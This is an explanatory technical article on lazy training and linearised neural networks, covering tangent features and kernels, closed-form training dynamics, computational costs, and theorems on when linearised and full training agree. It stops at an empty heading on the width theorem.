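# Lazy training and linearised neural networks: when a first-order expansion around a checkpoint matches real training

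## What does it mean to linearise a network at a checkpoint?

A linearised neural network approximates an ordinary one around a particular setting of its weights. It keeps only the linear part of how the outputs change as the weights move away from that setting. Training it is therefore a linear problem, and linear problems are well understood. Training is called "lazy" when the real network behaves like its linearised version throughout training. When this happens has been proved for some idealised networks. For networks used in practice it has to be tested by experiment, and most of the experiments concern image classifiers.

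### Networks and their training

A neural network is a function f(x; w). The input x might be the pixels of a photograph, and w is a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The network repeatedly multiplies by weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The units that carry out these steps form layers, and the width of a layer is the number of units in it (in a convolutional network, the number of channels).

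Training adjusts w so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs on the training examples lie from the correct answers. Gradient descent does this in small steps:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Two runs that use the data in different orders end up with different weights. One pass through the training data is an epoch. Theorists often let the learning rate shrink towards zero, so that the steps merge into a smooth path called gradient flow. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

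Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that anyone can write down the equations that govern training and record every weight. But the equations are nonlinear and coupled, with a very large number of variables, and almost nobody can solve them as they stand. Linearisation is one way to make them solvable.

### The first-order expansion

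Write w_s for the weights at the chosen checkpoint. The linearised model is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around them:

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w_s) + J_s(x)(w − w_s)

J_s(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight, computed at w_s for the input x. This matrix can be large. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) trains several image classifiers, including ResNet-20, which has about 274,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, ResNet-20 has a separate Jacobian for each photograph, with ten rows and about 274,000 columns. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes the formula as the sum of the output at the expansion point, which stays fixed during training, and a correction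 that accounts for all the change.

The model is linear in the weights, in the sense that doubling the displacement w − w_s doubles the correction. It is still nonlinear in the input, because f(x; w_s) and J_s(x) both come from passing x through the whole nonlinear network. People sometimes confuse it with a "deep linear network", which has no nonlinear functions in its layers and is linear in x but nonlinear in w.

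A single neuron is enough to see how this works. Take f(x; a, v) = a · max(0, v·x), with one number as input and two weights, and expand it at a = 2, v = 1. For positive x the neuron outputs a·v·x near that point, and the expansion is

2x + x(a − 2) + 2x(v − 1)

For positive x, if the weights move a little, to a = 2.1 and v = 1.1, the neuron outputs 2.31x and the expansion gives 2.30x. If they move ten times as far, to a = 3 and v = 2, the outputs are 6x and 5x, so the error is a hundred times larger. For negative x, the neuron's output and its derivatives with respect to the weights are zero at the expansion point. The expansion therefore gives zero whatever a and v become, whereas the real neuron would respond to negative inputs if v were set to −1. The linearised neuron is still nonlinear in x because it keeps its bend at x = 0.

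The hundredfold growth is typical. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) bounds the expansion's error on the training inputs by a constant times the squared distance of the weights from the expansion point. The constant measures how quickly the Jacobian changes as the weights move. So a linearised model can be accurate either because the weights move only a short way or because the Jacobian hardly changes over the distance they move.

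### Parents and children

The expansion can be taken at any checkpoint w_s, including the random weights where training starts. Much of the theory uses those initial weights because the statistics of random weights are tractable, but comparing an early checkpoint with a late one is often more interesting.

1. Train a network, the parent, in the ordinary way up to a time t_s, the spawn time. Its weights at that moment are w_s, the spawn point.
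2. Copy it. Each copy, or child, starts with the parent's weights and therefore with exactly the parent's outputs.
3. Train one child onward as an ordinary network. This is full training, and its Jacobian changes as its weights change.
4. Train another child onward in linearised form, with the Jacobian held at its value at w_s.
5. Compare the two.

Setting t_s = 0 linearises the network at initialisation. A child spawned after the parent's last step has no training left to do, so linearised and real training agree trivially. For a pretrained language model, the pretrained weights are the spawn point and fine-tuning is the child's training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) linearises the model at the pretrained weights and adds a penalty that keeps the weights close to them.

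Frankle and colleagues devised the copying step for a different purpose, to test whether random data order affects where training ends up. They trained two ordinary copies, neither of them linearised, on different random data orders. They then measured the network's error at 30 evenly spaced points along the straight line through weight space between the two trained copies. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error of the two copies, and they counted anything under two percentage points as no barrier. Two copies without a barrier between them lie in the same connected region of low error, though their weights may differ.

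A child spawned late has fewer training steps left in which to drift away, so the barrier might fall only because training is shorter. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained every child of two CIFAR-10 networks for the full number of steps, restarting the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. The barriers did not change.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues added the linearised child, and the terms "parent" and "child", in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020). In their main comparison, they trained the parent at a constant learning rate of 0.1. They then continued training the full child at 0.001, the smallest rate at which it converged within about 1,000 epochs, and trained the linearised child at the same rate for 200 epochs. They chose the low rate for the full child because the proofs that the two kinds of training agree assume very wide networks and very small learning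 rates. Slowing down the full child therefore removes one of the two possible reasons for a disagreement. The nonlinear advantage is the amount by which the full child still outperforms the linearised one. Fort and colleagues recorded the linearised child's error at whichever stopping time gave the best result on the test set, which favours the linearised child.

### Lazy training and feature learning

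Every smooth model follows its linearisation for the first few steps because its weights have barely moved. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) reserve the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the two paths stay close until the algorithm stops. "Lazy" refers to how little the Jacobian changes. A lazy network can still drive its training loss to zero, because small changes to its many weights push the output in the same direction and add up to a large change.

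The alternative is feature learning, also called the rich regime, in which the Jacobian changes substantially during training. Researchers disagree about what counts as a learned feature, but according to Simon and colleagues, everyone agrees that the activity of the hidden units on a given input must at least change from what it was at the start. This activity doesn't change in a network that is lazy from initialisation in the infinite-width limit.

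Simon and colleagues reproduced a small experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows both regimes in the same network. A "teacher" network with three hidden neurons labels points in the plane, and a "student" with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate it. The runs differ only in a fixed number that multiplies the student's output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grow substantially and cluster around the directions of the teacher's three neurons, so one could work out how the teacher works by inspecting the trained student. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also falls, but the weights barely move and no clusters form. Simon and colleagues compare this difference to the one between elastic and plastic deformation. A material under a small force stretches in proportion to the force and keeps its internal structure, while a large force rearranges that structure. *Deep Learning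 Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) draws a similar parallel with linear response, the regime in which a physical system reacts in proportion to a weak push.

Designers of training methods now mostly try to avoid laziness. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) uses the linearisation to define when a layer counts as lazy, then compares three ways of scaling a network with its depth. Loss on held-out data fell consistently as the network got deeper only under the scaling designed to keep every layer out of the lazy regime. Fine-tuning is a partial exception, since staying near the pretrained weights is often desirable.

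The main ideas appeared within about two years. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the tangent kernel, which measures the similarity between two inputs using the network's Jacobian at each, and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. That December, Chizat and colleagues posted the first version of their paper online. They argued that laziness comes from a choice of scale, often an implicit one, rather than from width itself, and that essentially any smooth model whose output starts near zero becomes lazy if that output is multiplied by a large enough factor. In 2019, Lee and colleagues showed what the infinite-width result means for the weights. All three groups expanded around initialisation. Frankle and colleagues posted their spawning procedure online in December 2019 and published it in 2020. Later in 2020, Fort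 and colleagues combined the two lines of work by linearising at spawn points throughout training.

### What it means for the two trainings to match

Saying that linearised training "matches" full training can mean at least three things: that the two trained models have the same weights, make the same predictions, or reach the same accuracy. The evidence differs for each claim.

The network and its linearisation match in weights if they follow nearly the same path through weight space during training. Misiakiewicz and Montanari say the gap between the two weight vectors should be much smaller than the distance training has moved them from the checkpoint. A small absolute gap is not enough, because in lazy training both weight vectors stay near the checkpoint and so are close to each other anyway.

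Two models make the same predictions when their outputs nearly agree, on new inputs as well as on the training examples. Misiakiewicz and Montanari regard this as the most important kind of agreement for statistical purposes, since it lets one study the simpler model and draw conclusions about the real one. Mathematicians can also prove such agreement under suitable conditions. For example, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) proves a bound for convex losses with a penalty on moving away from initialisation. For layers of large enough width n, the gap between the two outputs is at most a constant times a power of log n divided by √n at all times during training, so it vanishes as the layers widen.

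Matching accuracy is a much weaker claim than matching predictions. If two classifiers each get 90% of 10,000 test images right, their mistakes might fall on the same 1,000 images or on entirely different ones, in which case they disagree about 2,000. Fort and colleagues measure this by dividing the observed rate of disagreement by the rate expected if the two classifiers made their mistakes independently. With ten classes and 90% accuracy, independent mistakes would produce disagreement on about 19% of the images. But they used this measure to compare ordinary networks with one another, and compared linearised with full training by error rate.

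Models that make the same predictions have the same accuracy, but they don't necessarily have the same weights. For example, the neuron above computes the same function with a = 2, v = 1 as with a = 1, v = 2. The network and its expansion can also make different predictions with the same weights, because they are different functions of those weights. At a = 3, v = 2, the network outputs 6x and the expansion outputs 5x. Matching weights imply matching predictions only where the expansion is still accurate.

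For spawn points after initialisation, much of the experimental evidence shows only that the linearised and nonlinear networks agree in accuracy. Stronger forms of agreement can fail even when the linearised model improves, as Fort and colleagues found in one test. They trained linearised versions of a WideResNet, a wider relative of ResNet-20, from successive points in the parent's training, and beyond a certain epoch the linearised model's error began to fall. But when they put its trained weights back into the original nonlinear network, that network's accuracy did not improve.

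## How does the expansion produce fixed features and a fixed kernel?

A linearised model is a linear regression whose inputs are the network's derivatives with respect to its parameters. With squared loss, a formula therefore gives its outputs at any time in training, without running the training. This works for an expansion around any checkpoint.

### Tangent features

Suppose the network has a single output, so that its Jacobian J_s(x) is one row of numbers. With f_s(x) standing for the parent's output, the linearised model is

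f_lin(x; w) = f_s(x) + J_s(x)(w − w_s)

A regression that predicts house prices multiplies each feature of a house, such as its floor area, by an adjustable coefficient. In the expansion, the entries of J_s(x) are the features and the weight displacements w − w_s are the coefficients. These tangent features depend on x and w_s but not on w, so they stay fixed while training adjusts the coefficients.

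The neuron a · max(0, v·x), expanded at a = 2, v = 1, has tangent features (x, 2x) for positive x and (0, 0) for negative x. Misiakiewicz and Montanari write out the features of a whole two-layer network, in which each output weight contributes the activity of its hidden unit. With ReLU units, the weights into a hidden unit contribute the input times that unit's output weight if the unit is on, and zeros if it is off. A network with N hidden units and d-dimensional inputs therefore has N(d + 1) features. Training only the output layer would use just the N activities, and Lee and colleagues note that the network and its linearisation are then identical.

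### The kernel

Take one gradient step on a single training example x' with target y', using the loss ½(f(x') − y')². The step moves the weights by η J_s(x')ᵀ(y' − f(x')). To find the effect on the output for another input x, multiply by J_s(x). The output changes by

η J_s(x) J_s(x')ᵀ (y' − f(x'))

The product in the middle is the tangent kernel:

K(x, x') = J_s(x) J_s(x')ᵀ

The kernel K(x, x') measures how strongly correcting an error on x' changes the output for x. For the neuron, K(x, x') = xx' + 4xx' = 5xx' when both inputs are positive, and zero when either is negative.

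An ordinary network also has a tangent kernel at each point in training, and the same calculation describes how the network responds to a very small step. But the step changes the network's Jacobian, so the next step involves a slightly different kernel. In the linearised model, the kernel keeps the value it had at the checkpoint.

### Solving for the outputs

Let X be the list of N training inputs, y their targets, and K, written without arguments, the N × N matrix of kernel values between them. The loss is half the sum of squared errors. Under gradient flow, with time measured so that the learning rate drops out, the weights follow

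dw/dt = J_s(X)ᵀ (y − f_t(X))

Multiplying both sides by J_s(X) turns this into an equation for the outputs alone:

df_t(X)/dt = K (y − f_t(X))

The remaining error r_t = y − f_t(X) therefore obeys dr_t/dt = −K r_t. This is the equation for radioactive decay with a matrix in place of the decay rate, and its solution is r_t = e^(−Kt) r_0. The output for any other input x changes at the rate K(x, X) r_t. Adding up those changes from time 0 to t gives

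f_t(x) = f_s(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) (y − f_s(X))

where I is the identity matrix. Lee and colleagues derived this formula at initialisation, but the algebra makes no use of the weights being random. It does require K to have an inverse, which is possible only if the network has at least as many weights as training examples.

As t grows, the exponential vanishes and leaves

f_∞(x) = f_s(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f_s(X))

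This is kernel regression on the parent's errors. Each training example gets a coefficient, chosen so that the corrections exactly cancel the parent's errors on the training set. The correction for a new input is the sum of these coefficients, each multiplied by the kernel value between the new input and its training example. The model adds this correction to the parent's output.

A network with more weights than training examples usually has many weight settings that fit the data perfectly. Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out that gradient flow on the linearised model ends at the one closest to where it started. This happens because every update is a combination of the training examples' tangent features, so the weights never move in a direction that leaves all the training outputs unchanged.

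### Learning one error pattern at a time

The eigenvectors of K are patterns of error across the training set that shrink without changing shape. A pattern with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−λt). Take two training examples with

K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The pattern (1, 1), where the model is wrong by the same amount in the same direction on both examples, has eigenvalue 3. The pattern (1, −1), where it is too low on one and too high on the other, has eigenvalue 1. The shared error decays three times as fast because correcting it on either example also reduces it on the other.

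If the parent's output is too low by 1 on the first example and right on the second, the error (1, 0) is the sum of half of each pattern. At time t, the remaining errors are ½(e^(−3t) + e^(−t)) and ½(e^(−3t) − e^(−t)). The second is negative, so training temporarily pushes an output that was correct above its target. The overshoot peaks at about 0.19 when t is about 0.55, then fades as the slower pattern decays.

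A pattern with a tiny eigenvalue may take far longer to fit than anyone trains for, and the error in a pattern with eigenvalue zero never shrinks. Jacot and colleagues take this as a theoretical reason to stop training early. If the slow patterns are mostly label noise, a network stopped in time will have learned the fast patterns and little of the noise.

Real training takes steps of finite size. Each step of gradient descent multiplies a pattern by 1 − ηλ, so after k steps the factor (1 − ηλ)^k replaces e^(−λt). The pattern shrinks only if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1. For every pattern to shrink, the learning rate must satisfy

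η < 2/λ_max

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. In the example the limit is 2/3. At η = 0.7, the shared error is multiplied by −1.1 at each step and grows without bound, even though the other pattern is shrinking. These figures assume a loss summed over examples. Averaging the loss over N examples instead makes the limit N times larger.

Lee and colleagues use a stricter learning-rate limit, 2/(λ_min + λ_max), to prove that a real wide network stays close to its linearised version. The eigenvalues are those of the infinite-width kernel. The linearised model by itself converges at any learning rate below 2/λ_max.

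### A network with two weights

The network f(x) = uvx is small enough to solve completely, with or without linearisation. The parent has u = v = 1, so it outputs x. We train it on one example, x = 1 with target 2, where its initial error is 1.

The derivative of uvx with respect to u is vx, and with respect to v it is ux. At the parent's weights both equal x, so the tangent features are (x, x) and the kernel is K(x, x') = 2xx'. On the training example K = 2, and the closed-form solution gives

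f_t(1) = 1 + (1 − e^(−2t)) = 2 − e^(−2t)

The output approaches 2. The two features are equal, so both weights move by 0.5. For a general input x, the output approaches x + 2x · ½ · 1 = 2x.

In full training, the features change as the weights move. The two weights start equal and their update equations are symmetric, so they stay equal. Training stops when uv = 2, so u = v = √2, or about 1.414. Each weight has moved by about 0.414, and the trained network outputs 2x, the same function as the trained linearised model.

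| Trained weights | Value of u and v | Linearised model's output at x = 1 | Network's output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From linearised training | 1.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| From full training | 1.414 | 1.828 | 2 |

The two trainings can end with identical predictions but different weights. Putting the linearised weights back into the real network gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The excess of 0.25 is the product of the two displacements, 0.5 × 0.5, which is the second-order term that the expansion leaves out. Linearised training has to move the weights further because its predictions don't include that term.

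The two models also learn at different speeds. The real network's kernel on the training example is u² + v², which rises from 2 to 4 during training. The network's output at time t is 2/(1 + e^(−4t)), so it reaches 1.76 at t = 0.5, when the linearised model is at 1.63. The growing kernel also lowers the safe learning rate. The linearised model converges at any rate below 1, but the real network settles at its solution only if the rate is below 0.5, so at 0.8 only the linearised model converges to the target.

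### Many classes and other ways of training

With C classes, J_s(x) has C rows and K(x, x') is a C × C matrix. Its off-diagonal entries describe how an error in one class's score moves the score of another class. Stacking all the scores into one list of length NC leaves every formula above unchanged, though K now has NC rows and columns.

Jacot and colleagues showed that in the infinite-width limit this C × C matrix is a single number times the identity, so the network learns each class separately. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2023), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, tested whether this holds for finite networks, using 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images and four kinds of network. At initialisation the off-diagonal part shrank as the networks widened, but for most practical networks the matrix was very far from diagonal.

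Most classifiers train on cross-entropy instead of squared loss. The scores first go through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities p, and the loss penalises a low probability for the correct class. The equation for the outputs becomes

df_t(X)/dt = K (y − p(f_t(X)))

where y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The kernel is still fixed and the loss is still convex in the weights, so there are no bad local minima. But p is a nonlinear function of the scores, and the equation has no closed-form solution. Lee and colleagues solve it numerically, step by step. It has no finite end point either when K is invertible, because a probability reaches 1 only as the scores go to infinity. How far the scores have grown, and so what the trained model looks like, depends on when training stops.

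Momentum adds to each step a fraction β of the previous one. With squared loss the outputs then follow

f_(k+1) = f_k + ηK(y − f_k) + β(f_k − f_(k−1))

This is still linear, so one can solve it separately for each eigenvector. A pattern may now oscillate as it decays, and the step-size limit rises to 2(1 + β)/λ_max.

Minibatches also complicate the solution. A step on a batch B changes the output for x by η K(x, B)(y_B − f(B)), which uses only that batch's columns of the kernel. Each step therefore applies a different matrix, and the result depends on the order of the batches. One can multiply the matrices for a known order, but no single exponential replaces them. If K is invertible and the learning rate is small enough, training with squared loss still reaches the same end point, because every step is a combination of the training examples' tangent features.

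### Training without forming the Jacobian

Because these formulas are awkward or don't exist for common training methods, researchers often train the linearised model as they would any other. Lee and colleagues did this with a wide residual network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using momentum and batches of eight.

Storing the tangent features for such a run would be impractical. Even for the much smaller ResNet-20, the features of 50,000 images would fill about 550 gigabytes at four bytes per number. But training needs only the Jacobian's products with vectors, not the full Jacobian. A Jacobian-vector product, J_s(x)v, gives the change in the output when the weights move along v. Software computes it in a modified forward pass that tracks each intermediate value and its rate of change. Ordinary backpropagation computes a vector-Jacobian product, J_s(x)ᵀg, which goes from outputs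 to weights. Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, put the time for either product at about that of one forward pass.

*Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) sets out how to combine the two. One training step goes as follows:

1. Compute J_s(x)(w − w_s) with a Jacobian-vector product and add the parent's output f_s(x).
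2. Find the gradient g of the loss with respect to this output. For squared loss, g is the output minus the target.
3. Compute J_s(x)ᵀg with a vector-Jacobian product, which gives the gradient for the weights.
4. Move the displacement w − w_s by −η times that gradient.

Both products use the parent's weights at every step, so the program has to store w_s and the displacement separately. In the uvx example with η = 0.25, the first step moves each weight by 0.25 and raises the output from 1 to 1.5. This halves the error, matching the factor 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

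Linearised training is easy to run but slower per step than ordinary training, because each step adds a Jacobian-vector product to the usual forward and backward passes. *LQF* (2020), which fine-tunes linearised image classifiers, notes that the modified forward pass takes about as much computation as running the original network and avoids a separate backward pass for each example.

*Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes a software library that automates all this. Its function `linearize` takes a network and a set of weights and returns the linearised model as a new function, which any standard optimiser can train. `taylor_expand` does the same for quadratic and higher-order expansions. The library can also predict the course of training from a kernel, using the closed form for squared loss and numerical integration for other losses and for momentum.

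### What the kernel costs

You need the kernel, K, to predict the whole course of training from the formula or to find which error patterns shrink slowly. The number of entries in K grows with the square of the number of examples and the square of the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, K has 500,000 rows and 500,000 columns. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues, who used the full kernel, never computed it on more than 256 examples.

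Filling in the entries is expensive too. The obvious method computes the Jacobians and multiplies them together, which takes time proportional to N²C²P for a network with P weights. Novak and colleagues developed two alternatives that give the same answer:

- **Kernel-vector products.** A vector-Jacobian product followed by a Jacobian-vector product multiplies a vector by the kernel without building either Jacobian. This suits networks with many outputs and small sets of examples.
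- **Structured derivatives.** The Jacobian of a single layer is often highly repetitive. For a matrix multiplication it consists of copies of the layer's input, so the program can store one copy and work out the rest. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this was often the only way to compute the full 1,000 × 1,000 kernel block for a pair of images.

The kernel is also a sum of contributions from each layer, so a program can add them up one at a time without holding the whole Jacobian in memory. In *TorchNTK*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this method on an eight-layer, fully connected network with 1,000 inputs and one output. Computing the whole Jacobian at once ran out of graphics memory, while the layer-by-layer version needed about 12 gigabytes. A formula they derived by hand for fully connected networks needed less than 0.3 gigabytes and ran about 1,000 times faster than the quickest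 automatic method.

None of these methods makes the finished kernel any smaller. The pseudo-NTK does, by giving up the interactions between classes. It adds up the network's C outputs, divides by √C and treats the result as a network with a single output. This leaves one number for each pair of inputs, and the regression uses the same N × N matrix for every class. If the true C × C block is a number times the identity, the pseudo-NTK recovers that number exactly. Mohamadi and colleagues give the savings for kernel regression on all of CIFAR-10:

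| | Full kernel | Pseudo-NTK |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | over 1.8 terabytes | about 18 gigabytes |
| Jacobian-vector products | 250 billion | 2.5 billion |

Solving the regression also becomes up to C³ times cheaper, a factor of 1,000 with ten classes.

Mohamadi and colleagues proved that for fully connected ReLU networks of width n at random initialisation, the relative error of the pseudo-NTK shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof does not extend to later spawn points. In their experiments, the pseudo-NTK and the full NTK could drift apart during training by several measures, including their size and largest eigenvalue, but the predictions from kernel regression moved closer together and were almost the same after 50 epochs. Regression with the pseudo-NTK was also nearly always more accurate on test images. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest this may be because ignoring interactions between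 classes acts as a useful constraint, but they have no firm explanation. The pseudo-NTK thus seems a reasonable substitute for predicting a late child's outputs, but less reliable for studying the kernel's eigenvalues.

Other approximations use randomness. For networks trained to satisfy physical equations, *Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) estimates the kernel's entries from the kernel's products with random vectors. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) replaces the training set with a small synthetic one, then compresses the gradients, partly by random projection.

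Mohamadi and colleagues say that even the pseudo-NTK takes more computation on a full dataset than training the network by SGD. For large datasets, training a linearised child directly is therefore usually the practical way to measure its accuracy, and researchers compute kernels on samples of a few hundred or a few thousand images.

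## Which conditions guarantee that the two trainings agree?

Theorems can sometimes establish whether linearised and full training will agree without running both, using the network's derivatives at the checkpoint or its width. Most of these theorems essentially require the loss to fall a long way before the Jacobian changes much.

### A criterion from a single step

Let h(w) be the list of the network's outputs on the training inputs when its weights are w, and let y be the list of targets. Dh is the Jacobian of h, and D²h is the array of second derivatives of h. The norm ‖Dh‖ is the largest first-order change in the outputs that a weight change of length 1 can produce. The norm ‖D²h‖ is the largest change in the Jacobian per unit of distance the weights move.

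Chizat and colleagues compare the effects of one gradient step on the loss and on the Jacobian. For a step from w_s with a small learning rate η:

- the loss falls by a fraction of about η‖∇L‖² / L;
- the Jacobian changes by a fraction of at most η‖∇L‖ · ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖.

Training is lazy if the first fraction is much larger than the second. The learning rate and one factor of ‖∇L‖ cancel, which leaves

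‖∇L‖ / L ≫ ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖

For squared loss, L is ½‖h − y‖² and the size of its gradient is roughly ‖Dh‖ · ‖h − y‖. Substituting these and dropping a factor of 2 gives the criterion

κ = ‖h(w_s) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w_s)‖ / ‖Dh(w_s)‖² ≪ 1

κ is roughly the fraction by which the Jacobian would change over the whole of training. The parameters must move a distance of about ‖h − y‖ / ‖Dh‖ to remove the error, and the Jacobian changes by a fraction of up to ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖ per unit of distance.

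Chizat and colleagues note that a small κ is sufficient for laziness but not necessary. For example, a model with two weights and output u + 50z² starts at u = z = 0 with target 1. Its second derivative with respect to z is 100 and its Jacobian has length 1, so κ = 100. But the first derivative with respect to z is zero at z = 0, so z never moves, and u rises to 1 exactly as it does in the linearised model.

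The criterion can also be too optimistic. The estimate of the gradient's size is accurate only if the error lies mostly in patterns with large kernel eigenvalues. To remove an error in a slow pattern, the weights must travel further than κ suggests. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a condition that allows for this:

L_J · d / σ_min ≤ 1/4

Here L_J bounds how fast the Jacobian changes as the weights move, d is the distance the linearised model's weights must move to fit the data, and σ_min is the Jacobian's smallest singular value, the square root of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. Under this condition, some setting of the real network's weights fits the training data exactly, and the linearised solution approximates that setting. If L_J and ‖D²h‖ are about equal, the left-hand side can be up to λ_max/λ_min times κ, where λ_max and λ_min are the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues.

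### Three ways to make κ small

**Multiply the output by a constant.** Multiplying the network by α multiplies both Dh and D²h by α, so the ratio ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖² falls by a factor of α. The criterion becomes

κ = (1/α) · ‖αh(w_s) − y‖ · ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖²

If the output starts at zero, the initial error is ‖y‖ for every α, and κ falls as 1/α. Otherwise, the initial error grows with α, and κ levels off above zero. Chizat and colleagues therefore make the initial output zero, either by creating hidden units in pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so that their contributions cancel, or by subtracting the initial output from the model.

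The two-weight network uvx, with weights starting at u = v = 1, shows the effect. Subtracting its initial output and multiplying by α makes its output on the single training example α(uv − 1), and the target is now 1. The Jacobian of uv − 1 is initially (1, 1), with squared length 2, and the second derivative has norm 1, so κ = 1/(2α). Linearised training moves each weight by 1/(2α), while full training moves each by √(1 + 1/α) − 1.

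| α | κ | Linearised displacement of each weight | Full displacement of each weight | Gap between them | Largest output gap during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.086 | 0.135 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0488 | 0.0012 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.00499 | 0.000012 | 0.0016 |

Each tenfold increase in α reduces the weights' displacements about tenfold and the gap between them about a hundredfold, so the gap shrinks even relative to the distance the weights move. The output gap falls about tenfold.

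**Large initial weights can also make training lazy.** Some networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all their weights by λ multiplies the output by λ^q for some fixed q. A ReLU network with q layers of weights and no added constants is one example. Multiplying its initial weights by λ has the same effect on κ as multiplying its output by λ^q, so large initial weights lead to lazy training if the initial output stays bounded. Chizat and colleagues tested this on a 100-dimensional version of their teacher–student task, with 50 hidden units in the student and 1,000 training points. As they increased the spread of the initial weights, the student's test loss rose, then levelled off at exactly the loss of the linearised model.

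**Widen the network, with the right scaling.** Take a two-layer network whose output is α times the sum of the contributions of n hidden units. Its initial weights are independent and random, and the contributions average to zero. The quantities in κ then scale as follows:

- The initial contributions partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √n and the initial output has size α√n.
- Every unit adds to ‖Dh‖², which therefore grows as α²n.
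- Each unit's second derivatives involve only its own weights, so ‖D²h‖ depends on the most strongly curved unit, not on the sum over units, and has size α.

Putting these together, κ is at most about

1/√n + 1/(αn)

up to constants. If α = 1/√n, both terms vanish as the network widens. If α = 1/n, the second term stays constant however wide the network is.

### From one step to the whole of training

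The criterion concerns a single step, but the two trainings have to agree until training stops. Chizat and colleagues prove three bounds for a network whose output is multiplied by α and which is trained by gradient flow. They divide the loss by α² so that larger values of α don't speed up training. All three bounds require the Jacobian to change smoothly with the weights, which formally rules out ReLU.

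| | Assumptions | Output gap | Weight gap | Dependence on training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2.2 | Loss with a smoothly changing gradient; output starts at zero | O(1/α) | O(1/α²) | Constants grow exponentially |
| Theorem 2.3 | Squared loss; bounded initial error | O(k²/α) after k steps | O(k³/α²) after k steps | Polynomial growth |
| Theorem 2.4 | Strongly convex loss; invertible kernel; output starts at zero | O(1/α) | O(log α / α²) | None: holds for all time |

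The first theorem is the most general because it doesn't require the loss to be convex. Over a fixed time, the weights move by O(1/α), which changes the kernel by O(1/α) and creates a small gap between the outputs of the two trainings. With a general loss, this gap can grow faster as it gets larger, which is why the bound depends exponentially on time.

With squared loss, this feedback disappears, because the part of the dynamics that the two models share can only bring their outputs closer together. Only the change in the kernel pushes them apart. In Theorem 2.3, the output gap, divided by the initial error, is at most

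(k²/α) · (L_J / G²) · ‖αh(w_s) − y‖

Here L_J and G are the largest rates at which the Jacobian and the outputs change within some ball around w_s. Training must be too short for the weights to leave that ball. The number k is roughly the number of gradient descent steps at learning rate 1/G², so the bound is k² times a version of κ that uses worst-case values near the checkpoint.

The bound can be much larger than the true gap late in training. For α(uv − 1) with α = 100, the bound after 10 steps is about 0.46, while the true gap is below 0.00001 because both models have almost reached the target. Chizat and colleagues still consider the bound informative for large or ill-conditioned problems, where people usually stop training long before convergence.

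Theorem 2.4 removes the dependence on time but requires more. A strongly convex loss curves upward at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. Squared loss does this and cross-entropy does not, so for cross-entropy only the fixed-time theorem applies. The kernel on the training inputs must be invertible. Finally, α must exceed a threshold, which for squared loss and a zero start is

32 · ‖y‖ · ‖Dh‖ · L_J / σ_min³

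The training error then decays exponentially, and the two paths stay close forever. For the two-weight network, the threshold is α = 16, but the paths were already close at α = 10.

If the kernel is not invertible, the linearised model may be unable to fit the targets. Chizat and colleagues prove that full training then converges to a local minimum, not necessarily the best one, when α is large and some mild further conditions hold. The two trainings can therefore agree while both perform poorly. In Chizat and colleagues' tests on convolutional image classifiers, accuracy dropped as training became lazy.

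The weight bounds also bound the difference in predictions on new inputs. If the trained weights differ by O(log α / α²) and the network's derivatives are bounded on some set of inputs, the predictions differ by O(log α / α) everywhere on that set.

None of the three theorems assumes random starting weights, so they also apply at a later spawn point. Theorems 2.2 and 2.4 require the output to start at zero, which in this case means subtracting the parent's output. The practical difficulty is measuring or bounding the constants for a trained network. In fine-tuning, penalising movement away from the pretrained weights can also limit the gap between the two trainings.

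### The width theorem

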